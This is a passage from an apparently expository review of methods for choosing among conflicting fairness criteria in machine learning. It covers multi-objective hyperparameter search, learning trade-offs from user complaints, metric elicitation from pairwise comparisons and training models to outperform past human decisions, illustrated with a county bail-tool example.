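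ManyFairHPO, a system by Robertson and colleagues, treats each fairness metric as a separate objective. It uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a Pareto front across five objectives: predictive performance, demographic parity, equalised odds, equal true positive rates and a measure of individual fairness. People then examine the conflicts between the metrics and set weights, which is consistent with Weerts and colleagues' view that AutoML should leave such decisions to its users. Across five datasets and three types of model, optimising all the metrics together gave almost the same hypervolumes as optimising each separately (a correlation of 0.991). The severity of the conflicts depended strongly on the dataset, so a ranking of metrics that suits one problem may suit another badly.

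The example for the last stage uses American law school admissions data from the 1990s and two imaginary stakeholders. The university wants high academic standards, and its diversity committee wants a more diverse intake. They begin by giving performance and demographic parity a weight of 0.5 each, then compare two models with similar error. The model that does better on demographic parity accepts 13 per cent of black applicants, with a gap of 18 percentage points between white and black acceptance rates. The model that does better on individual fairness accepts 8 per cent, with a gap of 23 points.

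But the first model also admits more black applicants who are labelled unqualified in the data. The stakeholders worry that these students will struggle and that their results will reinforce prejudice. They change the weights to 0.5 for performance, 0.2 for demographic parity and 0.3 for individual fairness, and the system returns a model that fits the new weights. This is a plausible account of how seeing a front could change people's minds, but Robertson and colleagues wrote both parts, so it is not evidence that real committees would agree so easily.

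The final step also wastes part of the search. The evolutionary algorithm can find models like B, but the system then chooses by weighted sum, which can never select them. Robertson and colleagues allow for more complex formulas but do not test any.

The front may also be incomplete. In a separate comparison with a method that trains under a fairness constraint, ManyFairHPO won most of the trials. But with random forests on the law school data, the setting of the case study, the constrained method found dominating models in all ten trials for demographic parity and all ten for equalised odds. The university and its committee were therefore bargaining over models that another method could have improved, at least on performance and group fairness.

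## Letting user complaints decide which criterion to satisfy

The county could not choose among its three tools until somebody decided how much error to accept for a smaller gap. *A Theory of Learning with Competing Objectives and User Feedback* (Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a deployed system should learn such trade-offs from the complaints it receives. The first version of the paper, from 2020, dealt only with fairness, but the revised version covers any conflicting criteria, including the hundreds of metrics that a large recommendation service may track.

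Companies already do something like this by hand. Users of a recipe service, for example, mark a suggestion as "too spicy" or stop visiting. Specialists attribute each complaint to a criterion, such as the false positive rate for some group, and the company decides which criteria to improve. The improved system then attracts different complaints, and the process repeats. Awasthi and colleagues consider human involvement crucial, but they think a program could automate much of the process, including the choice of what to fix next.

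### The model

The developers start with a list of $k$ criteria and an incompatibility graph, in which each criterion is a node and an edge joins two criteria that cannot both be satisfied. Some conflicts involve three criteria. Under Chouldechova's identity, any two of PPV, the true positive rate and the false positive rate can be equal across groups, but usually not all three. The developers can represent this by adding a node for the joint criterion "equal PPV and equal true positive rates" and connecting it to the node for equal false positive rates. The program must then count the joint criterion as satisfied whenever both its parts are.

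A state is a list of which criteria are currently satisfied, written as $k$ ones and zeros. It is valid if no edge joins two satisfied criteria. At the start, none are satisfied. At each step the program either waits or satisfies one criterion $i$. Satisfying $i$ takes $c_i$ in computing and staff time and leaves every criterion joined to $i$ unsatisfied.

A batch of complaints then arrives. Complaints about criterion $i$ cause a loss between 0 and some maximum $B$, and the average loss $\mu_i^s$ depends on the state $s$. The program observes the losses but does not know the averages. If action $a$ takes the system to state $s'$, the expected cost of the step is

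$$c_a + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mu_i^{s'}.$$

The system pays the fixing cost once but the complaint losses at every step, so in the long run only the losses matter. The optimal state is therefore the valid state with the lowest expected loss:

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s} g(s), \qquad g(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mu_i^{s}.$$

### Why fixing the loudest complaint fails

Suppose there are three criteria, each incompatible with the other two, and fixing any of them costs 2. The average losses per step are:

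| Satisfied criterion | Loss from 1 | Loss from 2 | Loss from 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A manager who always fixes the criterion with the largest loss will cycle endlessly from criterion 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The three moves cost 2 + 4, 2 + 6 and 2 + 5, a total of 21, or 7 per step. Keeping criterion 2 satisfied would cost 4 per step, and even keeping criterion 3 satisfied, the worst of the three, would cost only 6.

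The manager goes wrong because users complain about the faults of the current state, not those of the next one. When criterion 2 is satisfied, the complaints about criterion 3 are real, but satisfying criterion 3 causes worse complaints about criterion 1. The manager can find this out only by trying the change or by having information about how the states are related.

Regret is the program's expected total cost over $T$ steps minus that of the best policy when the averages are known in advance, which is to move to $s^*$ and stay there. The manager's regret grows by 3 at every step. A good learning procedure also makes mistakes, but its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per step approaches zero.

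### Learning without trying every state

With three mutually incompatible criteria, there are only four valid states, including the one where no criterion is satisfied, so a program can try them all. With 20 criteria and no conflicts, there are 1,048,576 states. At one state per weekly batch of complaints, trying them all would take about 20,000 years.

Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each criterion's loss depends on only a few other criteria. The developers supply correlation sets, groups of at most $m$ criteria whose losses are related. Each set contributes to the losses of its members, and the contribution depends only on which of its members are satisfied. If all the sets have size one, a criterion's loss depends only on whether that criterion is satisfied, and the problem has $2k$ unknown averages. The example above is less simple because complaints about criterion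 1 produce a loss of 1 when criterion 2 is satisfied and 5 when criterion 3 is.

When each correlation set contains at most two criteria, the program can calculate the loss in a state it has never visited. Suppose three criteria are compatible, and criterion 1 shares one correlation set with criterion 2 and another with criterion 3. When no criteria are satisfied, the loss from complaints about criterion 1 is 6. Satisfying only criterion 2 lowers this loss to 4, and satisfying only criterion 3 raises it to 7. If both are satisfied, the loss is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. This is exact as long as criteria 2 and 3 do not interact in their effect on criterion 1. If they do, the developers need a correlation set containing all three criteria.

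A cover is a collection of states that supplies all the necessary comparisons. For $n$ correlation sets, each with at most two criteria, a cover never needs more than $4n$ states, because two criteria have only four combinations of satisfied and unsatisfied. With 20 criteria and 30 such sets, the program would need to visit at most 120 states.

The algorithm for this case first stays in each of the $r$ states of the cover for $N$ steps and averages the losses. It then uses those averages to estimate the loss of every valid state, moves to the state with the lowest estimate, and stays there permanently.

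The choice of $N$ determines the regret. Exploration takes $rN$ steps, many of them in poor states. After $N$ observations, the error in an average is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so choosing the wrong state may cost about $T/\sqrt{N}$ over the remaining time. Ignoring constants, the sum

$$rN + \frac{T}{\sqrt{N}}$$

is smallest when $N$ is proportional to $(T/r)^{2/3}$. Regret then grows as $r^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor and factors for the number of criteria and the size of the costs.

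The guarantee is reassuring only over very long periods. The algorithm as written sets

$$N = 10\,\frac{T^{2/3}(\log rkT)^{1/3}}{r^{2/3}}.$$

With three criteria and four states to visit, exploration would fill the whole period unless $T$ were above about 53,500, which is more than 146 years at one batch of complaints a day. The constant 10 is there to make the proof work. A developer would use a smaller one, but would then lose the proof's guarantee.

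### Optimistic estimates

A second algorithm mixes exploration with use of what it has learned. In its simplest form, for correlation sets of size one, it begins with $k+1$ states: one with nothing satisfied, and one for each criterion satisfied alone. These give a first observation of all $2k$ averages. From then on the algorithm acts on optimistic estimates, which are deliberately too low:

$$\tilde\gamma_i^b = \hat\gamma_i^b - 10B\sqrt{\frac{\log(kT/\delta)}{\tau_i^b}}.$$

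Here $b$ is 1 if criterion $i$ is satisfied and 0 if not, $\hat\gamma_i^b$ is the average loss observed in that condition, $\tau_i^b$ is the number of steps spent in it, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the estimates fail. The margin halves each time the number of observations quadruples. A condition that the program has seldom observed therefore has an estimate well below its average loss, which makes the program more likely to try it. If the losses turn out to be high, more observations raise the estimate and the program switches to another condition.

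The program moves to the state with the lowest optimistic total. It stays there for a number of steps equal to the number of times it has observed that state's least-observed condition. Each stay therefore doubles at least one of the $2k$ counts. No count can double more than about $\log_2 T$ times, so the program changes state at most about $2k\log_2 T$ times, and fixing costs stay small.

Regret now grows as $\sqrt{T}$, again ignoring other factors. When $T$ rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, $\sqrt{T}$ grows about 32-fold, compared with a hundredfold for $T^{2/3}$. The method extends to larger correlation sets if no criterion belongs to too many of them, but its running time rises steeply as criteria belong to more sets. In simulations with 50 and 100 artificial criteria, it did much better than the explore-first method when each criterion belonged to few sets, but the explore-first method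 was preferable when each belonged to many.

### Finding the best state

Both regret guarantees assume that the program can identify the best state once it has estimated the losses, which is itself a hard problem. With correlation sets of size one, satisfying criterion $i$ reduces the loss by $w_i = \gamma_i^0 - \gamma_i^1$ per step, where the $\gamma$s are the true averages. The best state satisfies the set of non-conflicting criteria with the largest total reduction. Suppose one criterion would reduce the loss by 5 but conflicts with two others, which would reduce it by 3 and 4 and are compatible with each other. A program that takes the largest reduction first gets 5 instead of 7.

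The same problem can be stated in terms of the criteria left unsatisfied. Let $y_i$ be 1 if criterion $i$ is unsatisfied and 0 otherwise. The program must solve

$$\min \sum_{i} w_i y_i \quad \text{with} \quad y_i + y_j \ge 1 \ \text{ for every edge } (i,j), \quad y_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

This is the weighted vertex cover problem, which means finding a set of nodes that touches every edge and has the smallest possible total weight. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A computer can easily check all of the roughly one million states for 20 criteria, but the hardness matters for services with hundreds of metrics, which the model is meant to help.

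A standard shortcut is to let each $y_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier, and then satisfy only the criteria whose value is below one half. The resulting state has at most twice the lowest possible loss. But with just three mutually incompatible criteria, if each saving is smaller than the sum of the other two, the solution to the easier problem has every $y_i$ equal to one half, and the program satisfies nothing. A developer could fix this by then satisfying, one at a time, criteria that don't conflict with any already satisfied. More importantly, a program that relies on the shortcut may stay forever in a state with up to twice the lowest loss, in which case its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

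### Complaints that follow no fixed pattern

The algorithms described so far require each state to have stable average losses. Awasthi and colleagues also consider an adversarial setting, where complaints may arrive in any order. In this setting, a complaint adds to the total cost only if its criterion is unsatisfied when it arrives. They judge an algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is the largest possible ratio of its total cost to that of a planner who knows every complaint in advance.

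When the criteria do not conflict, the problem resembles that of a skier who does not know how long the season will last. A skier who rents until the total rent equals the price of skis, and then buys, spends at most twice the lowest possible amount. Similarly, a program can wait until the losses from a criterion equal the cost of fixing it, and then fix it.

The skier's rule can cost far more than the best plan when criteria conflict. Suppose two incompatible criteria cost 100 and 1 to fix, and every complaint costs 1. Each round brings 100 complaints about the expensive criterion and then one about the cheap one. Over 1,000 rounds, the best plan is to fix the expensive criterion at the start and accept the complaints about the cheap one, for a total cost of 1,100. The skier's rule fixes both criteria in every round, and each fix undoes the other, so its total cost is 202,000.

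The remedy is to protect recently fixed criteria. Each fix creates a barrier equal to its cost, and complaints about conflicting criteria reduce that barrier. The program fixes a conflicting criterion only when its accumulated losses are at least as large as its own fixing cost and the remaining barriers around it. In the example, the program switches to the criterion with the lower fixing cost only after 50 complaints about it, and the total cost falls to 5,020. If every fixing cost is at least 1 and no complaint costs more than $B$, the algorithm's total cost is at most $2B+4$ times that of the best plan, whatever order the complaints arrive in. With complaints of size 1, this factor is six.

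### A test on census data

To show how the model might work in practice, Awasthi and colleagues applied the algorithm with optimistic estimates to the Adult dataset, 48,852 American census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They chose five criteria: overall accuracy, plus the true positive rate and the area under the ROC curve, each measured separately for black people and white people. Every fix had a cost of 1, and every correlation set had size one.

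The loss for accuracy was the error rate. For the other criteria it was the amount by which a group's figure differed from the overall figure, beyond a tolerance of 0.005. For the true positive rate of white people, for example, it was

$$\max(0,\ |\text{TPR}_{\text{overall}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{white}}| - 0.005).$$

The researchers trained a classifier for each of the 32 combinations of the five criteria. They rejected a combination if the loss of any criterion on test data exceeded 0.01, which left four valid combinations in the case they report. When the algorithm's change led to an invalid combination, the system dropped the criterion with the highest loss, other than the one just fixed, and repeated this until it reached a valid combination.

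At each step, the researchers used a random batch of test records to simulate complaints and computed the losses from that batch. After an initial period of exploration, the algorithm's loss quickly approached that of the best state chosen in hindsight.

The result confirms that the algorithm can find the best of a few states from noisy measurements, but it is little evidence that complaints are a good guide to criteria. The researchers computed the losses from the criteria's own formulas on random records instead of collecting complaints from users, so they could have found the best state by averaging over the test data, without online learning. The total also weights error and the gaps equally, so the researchers had already decided how to trade one against the other.

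### Settings that can take any value

Treating a criterion as either satisfied or unsatisfied leaves out choices that matter in practice. A county may be unable to equalise two rates exactly but able to keep them within 5 or 10 points of each other. The original model can approximate this by adding a separate criterion for each tolerance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, instead let each of the $k$ settings take any value from 0 to 1. They write that a journal version of the original model develops the adversarial setting further (*Balancing fairness: Learning with conflicting objectives and user feedback*, due in the *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* in 2026).

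In the new model, the program can choose any combination of settings directly, but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total change in settings. It learns how the complaint losses vary with the settings, and its benchmark is the best fixed combination. An edge between two criteria in the graph now means that the setting of one affects the loss of the other, even if both could be satisfied.

A standard learning algorithm, LinUCB, would choose the combination with the lowest optimistic loss at every step. Because each noisy batch of complaints shifts the estimates slightly, its settings keep moving, and the movement cost can grow in proportion to $T$. The new algorithm, Lazy Graph-LinUCB, leaves the settings alone until it has learned substantially more about at least one criterion. It measures this by the determinant of a matrix that summarises the observations, and makes a change when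 the determinant has doubled. If $d_i$ is the number of unknown quantities in the loss of criterion $i$, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest of these, regret is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{T}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i + \lambda k^2 d_{\max}\log T,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The left-hand term is the cost of imperfect settings, and Cortes and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on its growth in general. The right-hand term is the cost of movement, which grows very slowly. For a single threshold whose loss is a quadratic curve, and with the starting matrix used in one of their experiments, the bound on updates allows at most 22 changes in the first 1,000 steps and 32 in the first 10,000.

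Another version changes only the settings near the criterion that triggered the update. In a simulation with ten independent groups of criteria, updating each group separately required 131 group updates, compared with 410 when all groups were updated together. The benefit was largest for groups where learning was slow, because the joint method had kept updating them despite having little information about them.

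The only test on real data again used the Adult dataset. Both algorithms tuned one threshold, the predicted probability above which the classifier labels a person a high earner. The loss was the error rate plus the gap in true positive rates between men and women, with artificial noise added. Both algorithms started at a threshold of 0.2 and moved to about 0.9. Averaged over ten runs, the movement cost was 2.5 for the lazy algorithm and 14.0 for LinUCB.

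This is clearly more stable, but the threshold it settles on, 0.9, is questionable. A classifier with that threshold probably misses most high earners of both sexes, which may be the main reason the gap is small. The experiment also involves only one setting, so it does not test the graph. Cortes and colleagues leave large tests with several real criteria to future work.

### Where the graph and the criteria come from

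People supply the list of criteria, and complaints only affect which of those criteria the program tries to satisfy. Human analysts, or a classifier trained on past complaints, assign each new complaint to one or more criteria, or to none. Suppose defendants complain that a risk tool uses their parents' criminal records. If no listed criterion covers this, their complaints add nothing to the loss in any state, and the program treats the tool as satisfactory in that respect. Somebody has to notice the discarded complaints and write a new criterion.

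The graph also has to exist before the program starts. Awasthi and colleagues reply that developers can often derive it from past data by measuring how fixing one criterion affects the others. This is reasonable, but the resulting graph may show a permanent conflict where the training method was just weak. On the Adult dataset, a state counted as invalid if one training procedure could not satisfy its criteria within the threshold, though a better procedure might have succeeded. The test also required a separate training run for each of the 32 combinations of criteria, and 20 criteria would require over a million runs. Measuring only pairs would take much less computation but could miss conflicts that appear only when three criteria are combined.

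Conversely, Bell and colleagues' results on near-equality suggest that an edge based on a theorem may be too strict. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset may satisfy two generally incompatible criteria if a small tolerance is allowed, but they leave this to future work.

*Beyond Binary* partly answers the objection about the graph. Its guarantees still hold if the developers include too many edges, though the bound on regret grows. The developers can therefore start with an edge between every pair of criteria. The program then tries varied settings for a time and drops every edge whose estimated effect is small. This works if every real effect exceeds a known minimum, and halving that minimum makes the trial period four times as long. Cortes and colleagues present this as a theoretical result and do not test it. The method also assumes that the edges stay the same over time.

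*Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) describes a related method in which the program still needs a compatibility graph at the start of each round, though the graph can change between rounds. The graph records which fairness penalties each action may affect and which other actions' rewards the program will learn after taking it. The paper considers a regulator of political advertising on social networks who has to treat several parties fairly.

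### Whose complaints count

Someone must also decide how heavily to penalise each complaint. Simply counting complaints favours people who complain readily. Suppose version A of a service harms 1,000 people and version B harms 200, each equally badly. If 5 per cent of those harmed by A complain and 60 per cent of those harmed by B do, the company receives 50 complaints about A and 120 about B. A program that minimises the number of complaints would choose A, even though it harms five times as many people.

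Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge this "loudest voice" problem and warn against using the volume of complaints as the loss. In their experiment, they use the size of each violation instead. This avoids the bias but removes most of the reason for collecting complaints. If the loss is the measured gap between two groups, a company can measure it without waiting for complaints. Complaints can still alert the company to a criterion worth measuring, but how much that criterion matters then depends on the formula for the loss.

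As a compromise, the company could correct for how readily people complain. If it knew the two complaint rates in the example, it could divide 50 by 0.05 and 120 by 0.6 to recover the true numbers of people harmed. But to learn those rates, it would have to find people who were harmed and said nothing, perhaps by surveying a random sample of users, and the survey would be better evidence than the complaints.

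Coordinated users can deliberately distort the choice. A group could send thousands of complaints to inflate the apparent loss from violating a criterion it favors, or to press the company into adding a new one. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the classifier or a human analyst could screen out irrelevant complaints, but they do not fully address such manipulation. The adversarial algorithm does not solve this problem because it limits the loss from complaints that arrive in an unfavorable order but still counts a false complaint as a real loss.

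Missing complaints are harder to deal with than noisy ones because there is nothing to screen. Defendants in Broward County could not have discovered the racial gap in false positive rates from their own scores, since it appears only when many people's records are compared. A defendant kept in jail also cannot show that they would not have reoffended if released. A false alarm may therefore produce no complaint, while a release that leads to a crime is likely to produce many. A program that learned from complaints alone would then tend to tolerate false alarms.

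Awasthi and colleagues note that systems can also use indirect feedback, such as low click rates or users leaving. Such feedback helps a recipe service because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, but defendants cannot switch to another county's risk tool.

The model attributes each batch of complaints to the current state, but the effects of a decision about bail or credit may take months or years to appear. By then the program may have moved to another state, so the model would attribute the complaints to the wrong one. People may also stop complaining when nothing changes, and the drop in complaints would look like an improvement. Awasthi and colleagues suggest letting losses change over time, so that the loss from a neglected criterion grows, but they leave this to future work.

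Finally, the program learns by trying states on real people, including states that turn out to be harmful. A recipe service can recommend overly spicy meals for a week without doing much harm. A county using the same procedure would jail some people, or release others, partly to find out how many complaints result. The county could reduce the risk by excluding states it already considers unacceptable, but it would have to make that judgement before receiving any complaints.

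## Inferring the criterion from people's answers and past decisions

Complaints arrive only after a system has affected people, but a developer can also consult people before deployment. The developer can ask them directly in a survey what they consider fair, or infer a criterion indirectly from their choices between tools, their past decisions, or their descriptions of the task.

### Questions that compare two classifiers

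Few people could say exactly how much worse a wrongful detention is than a wrongful release, but many could say which of two tools they would rather use. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, turn such choices into a formula, an approach they call metric elicitation. They assume that a person judges classifiers by a hidden score. In the simplest case it is

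$$w \cdot \text{TN} + (1-w)\cdot \text{TP},$$

where TP and TN are the shares of all cases that the classifier correctly labels positive and negative. The aim is to find $w$ with as few questions as possible.

The classifier with a threshold of $w$ has the highest score. For a county that considers a wrongful detention four times as bad as a wrongful release, $w$ is 0.8. The score falls as the threshold moves away from $w$ in either direction, so a search can discard half of the remaining thresholds in each round.

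Suppose that a tool's predicted probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among 1,000 defendants, a threshold of 0.5 leads to 125 wrongful detentions and 125 wrongful releases, and a threshold of 0.75 leads to 31 and 281. A person whose hidden $w$ is 0.8 prefers the second result. In each round this person sees the results of five evenly spaced thresholds and compares each with the next, which takes four questions:

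| Round | Thresholds | Favourite | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875, 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.625, 0.688, 0.75, 0.813, 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.75, 0.781, 0.813, 0.844, 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.781 to 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.781, 0.797, 0.813, 0.828, 0.844 | 0.797 | 0.781 to 0.813 |

After 20 questions the range is narrower than 0.05. Its midpoint is 0.797, which makes a wrongful detention 3.9 times as bad as a wrongful release. Narrowing the range to 0.001 would take only 20 more questions. The number of questions needed to reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on that growth.

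Metric elicitation is automatic in the weaker sense that a fixed procedure gathers human input. Elicitation sets the weights in a formula that the researchers chose in advance.

### Mistaken answers and other kinds of score

People make mistakes, particularly when two options are close. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a person may answer wrongly when the scores differ by less than some amount $\varepsilon_\Omega$, but never otherwise. The error in each weight is then at most

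$$\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{2}{k_0}\sqrt{2k_1\varepsilon_\Omega}.$$

The constants $k_0$ and $k_1$ describe how many cases have predicted probabilities near the best threshold. If there are few, moving the threshold changes few decisions, and a person's answers reveal little about the weights.

The square root matters because a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in weight. In the example, if each wrongful release counts as 1 and each wrongful detention as 4, the best threshold, 0.8, has a total harm of 400 per 1,000 defendants. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 both have a total of 425, although the first wrongly detains 45 people and the second only 5. A person who overlooks a difference of 25 could end up with either threshold. The county would then conclude that a wrongful detention is 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful release if the person chose 0.7, or 9 times as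 bad if they chose 0.9.

The noise assumption also rules out careless answers to easy questions. Suppose the same person misreads the first comparison and chooses a threshold of 0, which detains everybody, over 0.25. The search then permanently discards everything above 0.5. If all the later answers are correct, the search ends at 0.484, which makes a wrongful detention slightly less bad than a wrongful release. Repeating some early questions would guard against such mistakes with little extra effort.

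The hidden score may also have another form. If it still has a single peak, the search finds the best classifier, but the weights it returns describe the person's trade-off only near that peak. For example, a doctor may want the fewest false alarms among tests that catch at least 95 per cent of cancers. The search could find that test and the weights that make it optimal. For a different group of patients, the same weights might select a test that catches only 90 per cent of cancers, which the doctor would reject. If the score has several peaks, the search may discard the highest one.

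Some common metrics, such as the F-measure, are ratios of two weighted sums. For these, Hiranandani and colleagues search for both the best and the worst classifier, then look for a formula that fits the trade-offs at both. In one test on real data, the numerator of the true formula gave true positives a weight of 0.8 and true negatives 0.2, but the procedure returned 0.23 and 0.77. The denominators differed too, so the two formulas gave roughly proportional scores to the classifiers in the test. The recovered formula might therefore choose suitable models, but anyone who took its weights to be the person's values would be badly misled.

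*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the approach to quadratic and more complex scores by treating them as nearly linear within small regions. None of these versions covers preferences that the counts of correct and incorrect labels don't reflect, such as wanting a model that people can understand.

### Adding fairness to the hidden score

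Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, apply the same idea to fairness. Their hidden score, where lower is better, is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_i a_i r_i + \lambda \sum_{u<v}\sum_i b_i^{uv}\,|r_i^u - r_i^v|.$$

The overall rate of error type $i$ is $r_i$, and its rate for group $u$ is $r_i^u$. The weight $a_i$ measures how bad that type of error is, $b_i^{uv}$ measures how bad a gap in its rate between groups $u$ and $v$ is, and $\lambda$ measures how much fairness counts relative to performance.

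The procedure first finds the $a_i$ using options that treat all groups identically, so every gap is zero and the answers depend only on the $a_i$. It then finds the $b_i^{uv}$ by varying the error rates of some groups while the others get a trivial classifier, which gives everybody the same label. This fixes which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values become ordinary differences and the same kind of search works. A final search finds $\lambda$.

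The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, which is efficient in theory but still demanding for a person. At the tolerance of 0.001 used in Hiranandani and colleagues' simulations, their formula gives about 550 questions for two labels and two groups, and about 1,230 for three groups. Some questions are also strange. For example, a judge might have to compare two tools that both detain every member of one group and differ only in how they treat the other. Many judges would reject both, and it might be hard to learn much from their answers about how they weigh ordinary gaps between groups.

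In simulations, the procedure closely recovered the weights of randomly generated scores. It also ranked 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets almost exactly as the hidden scores did, and came closer than default metrics such as accuracy. But all the answers came from a computer using the assumed formula, so the experiments confirm the mathematics without testing whether people judge fairness this way.

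The formula covers equalised odds and several related criteria, but not predictive parity, because positive predictive value is not a weighted sum of these error rates. A user who agreed with Northpointe about COMPAS would be answering questions designed for a different view of fairness. This version is automatic in the same weaker sense, though it does choose among criteria to some extent, since a weight of zero removes a gap from the score.

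### Ten people and a cancer test

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran the first test of metric elicitation with people. They trained a model on half of 699 breast tumour records and calculated the results of different thresholds on the other half. Ten participants, aged 25 to 28, saw charts of two tests' results per 100 patients and clicked on the test they preferred. Five said they knew nothing about healthcare, and two said they knew something.

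After the search, each participant answered 15 further random questions. The inferred score predicted 91 per cent of these answers on average, ranging from 73 to 100 per cent. All ten participants considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found comparing two charts easier than naming a number, which supports the method's basic idea.

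Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no baseline, which makes the accuracy harder to interpret. Since all ten participants leaned the same way, one fixed weight for everyone might have predicted their answers nearly as well.

The participants also disagreed widely about how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Their weights imply that it is between 1.8 and 31 times as bad. A hospital that wanted one test for everybody would have to combine these answers, and the result would depend on the method. Averaging the ten weights gives a ratio of about 5.5, while averaging the ten ratios gives about 10.5. Metric elicitation does not supply a rule for combining people's views.

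### Outperforming past decisions on every measure

Organisations often have years of recorded decisions, which may make it unnecessary to ask people new questions. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, propose training a model to outperform past human decisions on several measures of error and unfairness at once. A model that does better on every measure is better under any positive weighting of them, so nobody has to choose the weights.

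Each example in the training data is a set of decisions $\tilde y$ that people made on a batch of cases. Let $f_k$ be the measures, with lower values better, and let $\hat y$ be the model's decisions. The model is $\gamma$-superhuman if

$$P\big(f_k(\hat y) \le f_k(\tilde y)\ \text{for every } k\big) \ge \gamma.$$

A model that is 0.9-superhuman matches or beats at least 90 per cent of the human decision sets on every measure. Training cannot easily maximise $\gamma$ directly, because a small change in the model either leaves a comparison unchanged or suddenly reverses it. Memarrast and colleagues therefore minimise a smoother quantity called subdominance, averaged over the past decision sets:

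$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,(f_k(\hat y) - f_k(\tilde y)) + 1\big).$$

A measure adds nothing to the sum if the model beats the past decisions on it by at least $1/\alpha_k$. Training also sets each $\alpha_k$.

The county's three tools have errors and fairness gaps of (10, 20) for A, (16, 12) for B and (21, 3) for C. If its judges' past decisions have an error of 20 and a gap of 15, and both $\alpha$s are 0.5, the subdominance is 3.5 for A, 0 for B and 1.5 for C. The rule therefore picks B, which no weighted sum of error and gap can select. If the judges had instead had an error of 24 and a gap of 10, only C would beat them on both measures, and the rule would pick C. The judges' past decisions thus determine the trade-off between error and fairness without anyone having to state it.

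The $\alpha_k$ also work like weights when the model cannot meet the target on every measure. In one experiment, training set $\alpha$ to 62.6 for prediction error and 6.5 for equalised odds, so missing the target by one point on error added almost ten times as much to the sum as missing it by one point on equalised odds.

### How the method performed

Memarrast and colleagues simulated the human decisions. They trained existing fairness methods on random halves of their training data and used the resulting predictions as 50 sets of human decisions. In a second version, they first flipped 20 per cent of the outcomes and group labels at random to imitate human error. The four measures were prediction error and the gaps in demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive values. The table gives the percentage of decision sets that each method beat on all four measures, for the Adult census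 data and the COMPAS data.

| Method | Adult | Adult, noisy | COMPAS | COMPAS, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdominance | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalties for all three gaps | 42 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Adjusted for demographic parity | 16 | 86 | 100 | 80 |
| Adjusted for equalised odds | 0 | 66 | 100 | 88 |

Two other methods did not beat any of the sets. The new method is clearly the most reliable at the task it was designed for, but the task was sometimes easy. The supposed human decisions on COMPAS came from a method that, when trained on the full training set, was wrong about 45 per cent of defendants.

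A model that beats every set of past decisions is not necessarily the best available, either. On the noise-free COMPAS data, the classifier adjusted for demographic parity also beat every set. Its error was 34.6 per cent, against 36.7 for the new method, and it had smaller gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds. The new method was better only on predictive values, by about 0.3 points. A county that compared the new method only with its judges' decisions could miss such an alternative.

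This approach is automatic because people give input only at the start, when they supply the records and the list of measures. The criterion is then learned through training. The past decision makers also give input through their recorded decisions, although they were not asked how fair decisions should be.

### If the past decisions were biased

Memarrast and colleagues assume that past decision makers meant well and that their decisions reflect the right trade-off, apart from random mistakes. Such mistakes then help the method, because they make the decisions easier to outperform.

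Systematic bias also makes the decisions easier to beat, but with worse results. Suppose every judge in the county produced an error of 30 per cent and a gap of 30 points. A model with an error of 28 per cent and a gap of 25 points would count as fully superhuman, although all three of the county's tools have smaller gaps. If one of the 50 judges had been much fairer, that judge's decisions would make up only 2 per cent of the average that training minimises. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that a model could beat biased decisions on every measure and still not be fair enough.

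A large gap in the county's records could mean that judges wanted equal treatment and made mistakes, or that they did not care about the gap. A general theorem on inferring preferences from behaviour shows that observation alone cannot separate aims from errors, so the county needs outside evidence, such as a review of individual cases, to tell which explanation is right.

The county also cannot tell from bail records whether the defendants whom judges detained would have reoffended. It needs to know this to measure the judges' errors, so it would have to estimate those outcomes, perhaps from the same arrest records that critics distrust.

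### Trees of questions about the task

Some tools select a criterion from a description of the task. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, present the Fairness Compass, a decision tree they developed at the insurer AXA. The user first answers whether a law or policy requires equal representation. If so, the user chooses between equal numbers and equal proportions from each group. If not, the user answers questions about whether base rates differ, whether the criterion should reflect any difference, whether reliable outcome data exist, and which kind of error matters most.

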